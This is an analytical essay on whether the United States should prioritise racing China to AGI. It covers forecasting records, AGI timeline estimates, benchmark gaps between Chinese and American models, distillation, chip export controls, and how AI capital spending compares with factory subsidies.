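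Intercontinental missiles mattered as much as everyone thought, so the missile gap is a warning about misjudging a rival rather than about choosing the wrong technology. Much of the urgency about AGI depends on estimates of a rival. A Foreign Policy article summarised by Minval draws this parallel and argues that Washington may now be watching the quality of models when it should be watching how widely each country uses them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, says that people who believe China is winning often mistake its ambitions for achievements. AI is easier to check than missiles were, because anyone can test a model that China has released. But a security specialist points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) that Chinese companies also have unreleased models.

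Famous failures are a biased sample of forecasts. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and the United States had them six years later. But the letter also suggested that such a bomb might be too heavy to carry by air. In all of these cases, people recognised an important technology but were wrong about its form, its timing or what a rival would do with it.

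### Forecasts about AI

AI researchers have a long record of expecting too much too soon. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

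More recently, many forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

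The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey about the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, or substantially help to, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so if the proof announced in November 2026 stands, this happened about fourteen years before the deadline.

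These surprises came mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer and developers can train an AI on huge numbers of problems. Forecasters who expected AI to win Olympiad medals later than it did may not be making the same mistake about an AI that can run a hospital's accounts for a year. A country needs the second kind of AI to get the economic gains described in the dominance argument.

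Some forecasters have erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In its latest update, the group estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. As with the missiles, the forecasters did better on the technology than on what a foreign government would do with it. In the scenario, China's government had brought the country's AI projects together and made computing power a top priority by mid-2026, which the group now says doesn't seem to have happened.

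### When forecasters expect AGI

Dates for AGI differ partly because forecasters are dating different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
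| Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median mid-2028 |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with human judges who try to catch it out, and also passes tests of knowledge, programming and robotics | Median September 2032 |

The institute's definition is closest to an AI that can do nearly all economically valuable mental work. Its 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. In that case, the experts put a 25% chance on AGI arriving by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The chance would therefore reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine two medians, which may come from different people.

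Kokotajlo's event, which the group calls an Automated Coder, is much narrower. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the later update shortened the group's forecasts slightly. That update includes a simple version of the reasoning. Kokotajlo thinks AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as productive, that the extra productivity doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to twenty times normal productivity. The extra therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

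5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

This points to 2028, but the date depends heavily on the starting figure. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, which would shorten the wait to about 13 months. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 times, taken from a study by the research group METR, would lengthen it to about 44 months. A reader called Jeff objected on Econlib that forecasts like this need breakthroughs nobody has yet made to arrive exactly on schedule. The group's forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, so they would be too early if a government slowed it down.

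On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the question's robotics test might delay the date even if AI could already do most office work, and that an AI could pass every test and still be unable to carry out long projects. It adds that Metaculus users seem to be unusually interested in AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting market with the same criteria, gave an average of 2036, though small chances of very late dates pull an average later than a median.

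Murphy and her colleagues found that about half of the variation in these forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so anyone who consults the forecasts has to decide which experts to believe. They also found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about.

Poor forecasts do not justify planning as if AGI were far off. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is 2050, and she gives a 50% chance that AGI comes between 2045 and 2055. If her errors follow a bell curve, she should give about a 2% chance that it comes before 2035. If she learns that forecasters like her have a poor record and widens her 50% range to between 2035 and 2065, that chance rises to 25%. The chance that AGI comes after 2065 rises by the same amount. This added uncertainty makes a car plant that takes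 ten years to earn back its cost a riskier investment. It also makes an AI programme that pays off only if AGI comes by 2035 riskier, unless AGI was already unlikely to come by then, as in this example.

The institute also asked its panel how much AI will matter by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it will matter about as much as a technology of the century, such as electricity, a 24% chance that it will matter as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. Together, these give about a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity. But electricity did not let any country dominate the others, so a government could accept these figures and still expect several countries to have powerful AI.

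### Official lists of important technologies

The best-known lists of technologies that matter to national power all have several entries, and AI's place on them varies.

| List | What is on it | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China 2025 (2015) | Ten industries, including robots and machine tools, ships, electric vehicles, power equipment and medicines | No separate entry |
| Pentagon's critical technology areas (2022) | Fourteen areas, including biotechnology, quantum science, space, energy storage and microelectronics | One of the fourteen |
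| Pentagon's revised list (November 2025) | Applied AI, biomanufacturing, logistics under attack, quantum and battlefield information, directed energy, and hypersonic weapons | One of the six |
| Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) tracker | 74 technologies | Several entries |

China's 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, is old enough to be useful evidence. It did not give AI its own entry, and China published a national AI plan only in 2017, the year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But China's planners also supported electric vehicles early, and China now leads the world in that industry. Planners can therefore miss a technology that many people now consider decisive and still choose some others well.

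The Pentagon cut its list of critical technology areas from fourteen to six in less than four years, and space and energy storage lost their separate entries. Both were still important to war, but a new administration had different priorities and wanted a shorter list. According to The Cipher Brief, American intelligence agencies named both quantum computing and AI as central drivers of power in their March 2026 threat assessment.

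ASPI ranks countries in 74 technologies by their share of the most highly cited research. China leads in 66 of them, according to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*. But a country can lead in research on a technology without being able to make it. ASPI has put China well ahead in research on aircraft engines, yet China still has no certified commercial jet engine in flight (Girishankar 2026, *Tech Edge*).

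A list of 74 technologies can also easily include the ones that turn out to matter. An official who adds a technology to a list doesn't have to say how likely it is to change the balance of power, or what he would give up to pay for it. The lists show that governments believe technologies other than AI matter, but not that any of them matters as much as AI.

Girishankar has a better argument for breadth, which is that technologies depend on one another. The United States controls 90% of the market for AI chips, but making chips requires rare earths, and China processes 90% of those. In 2025, China used that control to put pressure on other countries. Refining ore is an old industry that few people would have ranked beside AGI, yet it gave China leverage. That leverage is far short of domination, though, and other countries can build refineries.

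### How other technologies could shift power

Drones have already changed the balance between some countries. In 2020, Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy many of the tanks and air defences on the Armenian side in Nagorno-Karabakh, and won the war in 44 days. A cheap drone can destroy a tank that costs thousands of times as much, which gives an advantage to the side that can replace its losses in large numbers. A country with the best AI but few drones might therefore lose to one with adequate AI and millions of them.

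Batteries and cheap electricity would help China less directly. China imports most of its oil, largely by sea, so the American navy could threaten to cut off much of the fuel for Chinese lorries and cars. Electric vehicles charged from Chinese power stations weaken that threat. Cheap power also makes factories and data centres cheaper to run, and better batteries let drones and submarines travel further.

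A large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that protect much of the world's encrypted communication. The first country to build one could read its rivals' secrets, including messages it had recorded years before. Quantum computing has a clearer finish line than AI, because a machine either can break a given code or can't. But the advantage would disappear as other countries changed their codes, and the American standards agency published replacements in August 2024.

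Biotechnology might change who can threaten whom. A poor country that could engineer a dangerous virus could deter a rich one without building missiles, but the virus might spread back to its own people. A country that could vaccinate its whole population within weeks would have much less to fear, and might be readier to use such a weapon or to resist anyone who threatened to use one.

Armies use satellites to find targets, guide missiles and talk to their own troops. If one side could destroy its enemy's satellites and quickly replace its own, the enemy would lose some of these abilities. Reusable rockets make replacement cheaper, so frequent launches give a country an advantage. Weapons in orbit that could reliably shoot down missiles would matter more, because they could weaken nuclear deterrence. But as with Aschenbrenner's interceptors, a few failures could cost the attacker a city.

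None of these routes clearly leads to world domination, but neither do most of the ways AGI might help a country, unless an intelligence explosion gives that country a lead of decades. This weakens one argument a supporter of AGI could make, that AGI should come first because the other routes don't clearly lead to domination. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that electricity, steel and computing became essential to armies without a Manhattan Project.

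### Whether AGI would speed up all the others

The best reply is that AGI would help to invent the other technologies on the list. A country with millions of artificial researchers could put them to work on batteries, vaccines and quantum computers at the same time. Programmable Mutter suggests that this idea may have been behind the Biden administration's willingness to damage relations with China over chips, since an AI that could improve itself and advance many other technologies would justify almost any sacrifice. If the idea is right, much of the value of winning in biotechnology or energy should be credited to AGI.

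How much AGI would help depends on what is holding each technology back. The American company Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, and regulators authorised it that December. Manufacturing and trials took up nearly all of the eleven months in between, and in the trials researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. AGI might also have planned better trials or found a quicker way to make the doses, but researchers would still have had to wait for volunteers to fall ill.

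Battery researchers have to charge and drain their cells many times to see how they age, and a new mine often takes more than a decade to open. By contrast, much of the work on quantum computers is finding better ways to correct errors, which is largely mathematics. Drone software should also improve quickly, but Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What* that a lead in AI models is not a lead in everything, because the drones themselves need minerals, components, factories and trained units. AI development has physical limits too. The Alexander Hamilton Society expects AGI to speed up science and engineering greatly, but notes that data centres in some places wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

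Robots could shorten these delays by running many more experiments at once, and good simulations could make some experiments unnecessary. But any physical work that AI cannot shorten would still limit the overall gain, as in the ten-year missile programme. A country could also need the other technologies before it has AGI to help with them. If the institute's experts are right about the date, a government that neglected drones in 2026 to wait for AGI could face several wars without either.

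### What the next dollar would change

Even a government that thinks AGI by far the most important technology should not necessarily spend its next dollar on it. The value of extra spending is

value = rise in the chance of winning × chance that the prize exists × size of the prize

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend on either AI or industry. Spending it on AI raises the chance of being first to AGI by 2 percentage points. Being first is worth 100, but only if the lead lasts long enough to bring dominance, to which the government gives a 0.3 chance. The expected value is 0.02 × 0.3 × 100 = 0.6. Spending the money on industry raises the chance of winning a smaller prize, such as a secure supply of drones and power equipment, by 5 percentage points. That prize is worth 20 and has a 0.7 chance of existing, so the expected value is 0.05 × 0.7 × 20 = 0.7. Industry is the slightly better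 choice, although its prize is only a fifth as large.

The numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Value in AI | Value in industry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The prize for being first exists with probability 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| The AI money adds only half a point, because AI is already well funded | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| The industrial money adds only one point, because it goes to a failing plant | 0.6 | 0.14 |
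| The industrial money also adds one point to the chance of being first, because it builds chip factories | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Being first is worth 1,000 | 6 | 0.7 |

The last row is the strongest case for AGI. But a technology that could be worth 1,000 could probably also do damage on that scale. If the extra spending on AI added one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that did 1,000 in damage, such as a war or losing control of an AI, the expected loss would be 10, and the government would do better to keep the money.

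The effect of the money is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because it requires a conditional forecast comparing what would happen with and without the government spending. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions about the future. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions, and the AI did significantly worse. How much of a lead a dollar buys also depends on what AI and industry are short of, which can't be determined from a forecast of AGI's date.

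Being unsure whether the prize exists does not in itself favour factories. A government that thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 should use the average, 0.3, which gives the same answer as before. But if it will soon learn which figure is right, it can gain by keeping some of its money free until then. It can choose industry if the probability is 0.1, for a value of 0.7, or AI if it is 0.5, for a value of 1.0. On average, it gets 0.85 instead of the 0.7 it would get by committing everything to industry now. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay reduces this value by less than 0.15, but it might reduce it by more if a rival is only months behind.

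## How large the AI lead is now, and what it has brought

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models four to nine months behind the best American ones. That is close to the six-month head start in the earlier example of two countries with equal military technology. The United States may therefore already have a lead that would matter in an intelligence explosion, if it could keep it.

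Much of the evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* separately compares models' skill at cyberattacks. Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also run their own tests. CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* in July 2026, and AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone can download the weights of an open model, while a closed model stays on computers that its developer controls.

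| Source | Comparison | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | China and the United States, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | China and the United States, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | China and the United States, general ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
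| AISI | Open and closed models, cyberattacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cyberattacks | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Half of these figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The two comparisons give similar results because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. But if an American company published its best model, open models would catch up immediately, even if China had made no progress. And if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, as Alibaba has done with Qwen 4, a comparison based on open models would leave it out.

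Epoch's comparison of the two countries stops in December 2025, but its later scores allow a rough update. In April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025. That put it about five months behind American models at release.

The four-month figure in the table is a low estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, or about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by about 14 points a year.

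### Why the estimates differ

The measured lead depends even more on the choice of tests. On the results DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was level with one released eight months earlier. DeepSeek itself admitted to a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry*. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of public mathematics problems. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

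Unpublished tests are more trustworthy than public ones because developers can train their models towards a public test. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion and finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and those companies may run them badly.

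News reports often give the lead as a percentage, which can make it look very small or very large. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's figure of 2.7%. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes an October analysis based on LiveBench, a public test on which a newer DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. But Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports a British and American test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%. When the best models get most questions right, their scores can't differ much, but on a hard test, models a few months apart can score very differently.

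China may have fallen further behind since the summer. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index run by the company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the lag could now be as long as nine months. This is a journalist's estimate, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models.

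### Compute, revenue and use

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 points of it. A large advantage in compute has therefore produced a lead of only months, perhaps because a follower that can learn from the leader needs less compute. Compute also limits how many copies of a finished model a country can run, which tests of a single copy don't measure.

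The gap in revenue is larger still. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales extended over a year) at more than $65 billion. According to CAISI, the Chinese developer Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and has doubled its revenue every year since 2022. If it doubles again in 2026, it will earn about a three-hundredth of Anthropic's figure. Z.ai is only one company, and China's larger technology firms don't depend on selling models. But a Bloomberg analyst cited by Mint thinks the whole Chinese industry may lose money until 2030, because more than 1,100 language models are competing on price.

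Revenue is a poor measure of how much AI models are used, because Chinese developers charge little and let people download their models for free. On cyber tasks that both models could complete reliably, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Tom's Hardware writes that people who want the most capable AI they can run on their own computer usually have to choose a Chinese model, which puts China ahead in that category.

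### How often the leader changes

Every model that has topped Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, but the leading company has changed often. The table uses the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Took the lead on | Company | Model | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 103 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 70 |
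| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | At least 84 |

These margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In the earlier edition of the index that Epoch AI used to compare the two countries, Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2, so Google would not have lost the lead in December. On 5 February, OpenAI and Anthropic released models less than 1 point apart. The index also leaves out unreleased models. Nobody can say exactly who was ahead each month, but no company pulled away from the others.

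Anthropic's prediction to investors that the leaders would soon be impossible to catch has therefore not come true among the American companies. The United States' lead over China has lasted much longer than any one company's lead over the others. The country stays ahead when one American company overtakes another, and a discovery at one of them may reach the others before it reaches China.

### How the lead leaks

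A rival can sometimes match an advance knowing only that it is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but kept the method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published the weights and an account of how it had trained them. American researchers could read that account too, so China's habit of publishing its models also helps the United States, which is in the lead.

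Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but Qian argues that few have left the United States for China. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She estimates that Chinese labs pay about an eighth of what American labs do, and adds that a shortage of chips leaves their researchers less free to try new ideas. Even a few departures may matter, though, if the people who leave know the most valuable methods. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI.

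Distillation, or training on a better model's answers, now appears to be a more important leak. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that in September Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Anthropic made this count itself, and it benefits if customers and governments believe that its rivals copy it. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to changes in the model's design.

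American companies made distillation harder, and the effects on Z.ai and Moonshot are the best evidence that it helped. People familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that better safeguards were part of the reason it missed its November date for GLM-5.5. Moonshot switched to collecting answers from Google's and Meta's models, according to GSMinfo's Russian-language summary of the Reuters report. One company can't stop distillation by guarding its own model well if its competitors don't do the same.

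Chinese developers have also been renting American chips in other countries. Since 19 November, operators of certain overseas data centres have needed an American licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all such access. If Moonshot were China's only leading developer, and each new model were seven months behind when released, China would be 13 months behind just before the next release with a six-month gap, and 19 months behind with a twelve-month gap.

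In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to slow updates to existing models, which developers make in post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks. He expects the chip rule to slow pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new model its basic abilities. But a shortage of chips could soon slow both stages. Qian cites an estimate that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power by late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

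Outright theft also happens. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while he worked with Chinese start-ups. Such plans are useful only to someone who can get the hardware made.

### Whether AI progress feeds on itself

In Sytsma's model, a lead grows without limit if better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, which looks like the effect of one change of method rather than continuing acceleration.

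A straight line on this index isn't conclusive, because the units partly depend on how Epoch combines the tests, and AI might already be contributing a lot to research that is becoming harder. The gap between the two countries is a more direct test of Sytsma's condition. On Epoch's scores, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 4 points just after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, about 8 in December, and still about 8 in late May 2026. A self-reinforcing lead should have kept growing, though five months is a short test and the scores are uncertain by several points.

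The companies' own measurements look more dramatic. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the intern completed successfully.

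Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling of its research pace, which is consistent with the 26%. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace. The share that Claude leads grew very quickly in six months, so this reassurance may not last long.

The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American lead may already be widening because American companies use AI to build AI. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot will make this hard to check. If China falls further behind in 2027, the cause could be automated research in America, fewer chips in China or better defences against distillation. Only the first would show that America's lead is helping it pull further ahead. A Chinese company could overcome the other two by finding new chips or new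 ways to copy American models.

### What the lead has brought so far

Cyberattack is the clearest example of an ability that American companies have and Chinese ones lack. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so they could first find and fix weaknesses in their software. CAISI later tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. Mythos Preview completed 57% of the possible steps, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 completed 21%.

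AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. It estimates that they have only four to seven months before anyone can download a similar model without effective safeguards, and warns that this estimate can't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview made. The United States could have the model that is better at hacking and still be open to attack, because a follower's model can already do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

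Anthropic's $65 billion is a very large amount for a young company but only about 0.2% of American national income, and much of it is a cost to other American firms that buy its services. The money may not be secure either. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's growth. Customers who need only what those two models can do can buy it for less.

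AI's effect on productivity is harder to see the further one looks from the individual worker. Stanford's report, as Caixin Global summarises it, gives gains of 14% to 50%. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it. The same delays held back electricity and computers, and so far they have held back AI too, even in software, where it is strongest and needs no new factory.

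### Whether China is in the same race

China's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan that its State Council published in August 2025, promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also aims for the whole economy and society to be "intelligent" by 2035, but sets no date for AGI.

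A target for adoption is easier to meet than a target for productivity, because a phone with an AI assistant could count towards the adoption target even if its owner ignores the assistant. Figures for use do not show a clear Chinese lead. China's internet information centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or about 37% of the population. Earlier that year, the Pew Research Center found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, which is only one of several generative AI products. In a Census Bureau survey, the share of American firms that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months of 2026. We can't use these surveys to rank the two countries because their questions were different.

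People who think Beijing cares more about putting AI to use than about leading at the frontier point to AI Plus, cheap open models and China's strength in robots and factories. If they are right, a seven-month lead at the frontier matters little. A hospital that takes three years to reorganise itself around AI loses little by starting with a model that is seven months out of date.

But Chinese developers still act as if the frontier matters. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe, and Z.ai designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters, up from 750 billion in GLM-5.4. The benefits China hopes to get from spreading AI through its economy also depend on how good its models are. If American safeguards make those models worse, a hospital that reorganises itself around AI will be relying on a worse model.

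The choice between the two views depends mostly on how fast AI improves. If it improves by 14 points a year, the follower gets this year's best AI next year, and how it uses that AI over the following decade probably matters more than the delay. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of months could equal years of progress at that rate.

American policymakers already value the months of lead for another reason. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that democracies can slow AI development for safety only by as much as their lead over China, so they should make that lead as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

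## Whether factories and AI compete for the same resources

A government that wanted a longer lead in AI could try to fund it by cutting spending on factories, but American factory subsidies are small compared with what companies already spend on AI. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the October forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to get $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, close to the roughly $725 billion they had planned in the spring. That is about $14 billion a week. By April 2026, the Commerce Department had paid out only $13.1 billion in total under the main federal programme for chip factories, created by the CHIPS and Science Act, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

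| Spending | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | The companies |
| Factory construction, September 2026 | $170 billion a year | Nearly all private owners, some with subsidies |
| Data-centre construction, October 2026 | $105 billion a year | Private owners |
| CHIPS Act direct funding, total | $31.5 billion | Federal government |
| CHIPS Act direct funding paid by April 2026 | $13.1 billion | Federal government |

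The first and third rows overlap because the companies' capital spending includes some of the data-centre construction. In the third quarter, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking and 35% to data centres. Some of the four companies' spending has little to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, for example, and its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent that quarter. But the total leaves out other large spenders. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds as much as $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and gives a total of up to $828 billion.

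The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) shows factory construction 17% lower than a year before. Peck (2026) reports in *Data center boom stays red-hot* that data-centre construction rose by 93.9% in the year to October. Americans spent nearly four times as much on building factories as on building data centres in autumn 2025, but now spend 1.6 times as much.

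### Whose money it is

Officials could move very little of this money from one use to the other. Only about $3 billion of the $170 billion is for publicly owned plants, and the rest is for privately owned ones. But the Census Bureau sorts projects by owner, so a private chip plant with a large federal grant still counts as private.

Congress appropriated $39 billion for chip facilities and equipment and $11 billion for chip research, according to GAO. The Commerce Department has some freedom within those limits. It cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the research money, and it now considers whether a company will hand over shares in return when deciding how much to give it. But the department would need a new law to spend the factory money on training an AI model. Fiscal year 2026 was also the last for which it was due to receive any factory money, according to the Congressional Research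 Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*.

Tax credits are harder to count. The owner of a chip plant can claim 35% of qualifying investment, so a $20 billion plant could cost the Treasury up to $7 billion, more than half of all direct funding paid out by April. To qualify, the owner must start building before 31 December 2026. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 added a credit for each battery, solar panel and similar product made in America, with no overall limit. Congress's estimators first expected the credit to cost about $31 billion over ten years, and later estimates were several times higher. In July 2025, Congress ended the credit early for wind-turbine parts. These credits cost nothing unless somebody builds a plant, so there is no existing fund to redirect, but repealing them would save money that Congress could spend on AI.

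Moving money from AI to factories is just as hard. If Microsoft cancelled a data centre, it would keep the money. A government could tax that money and subsidise a steel mill, or make data centres less attractive and hope that investors chose factories instead. The tax code currently favours both, since the 2025 tax law lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of new servers and many new factory buildings. AI companies therefore also get public help, by paying some of their tax later, but the table doesn't include it.

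### What more money would buy

Suppose that Congress could move money freely, and that money was all the AI effort lacked. The compute used to train the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year. If a country has a fraction s more compute than it would otherwise have had, it reaches any given level earlier by

ln(1 + s) / ln 5 years

Having 10% more compute is worth 0.095 ÷ 1.61 = 0.059 of a year, or about three weeks. A doubling is worth about five months. If the price per unit of compute stays the same however much a country buys, 10% more would cost about $72.5 billion, a tenth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

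| Extra money for AI | Extra compute | Lead gained |
|---|---|---|
| $13.1 billion (CHIPS Act funding paid by April 2026) | 1.8% | 4 days |
| $31.5 billion (all its direct funding) | 4.3% | 10 days |
| $72.5 billion | 10% | 3 weeks |
| $725 billion | 100% | 5 months |

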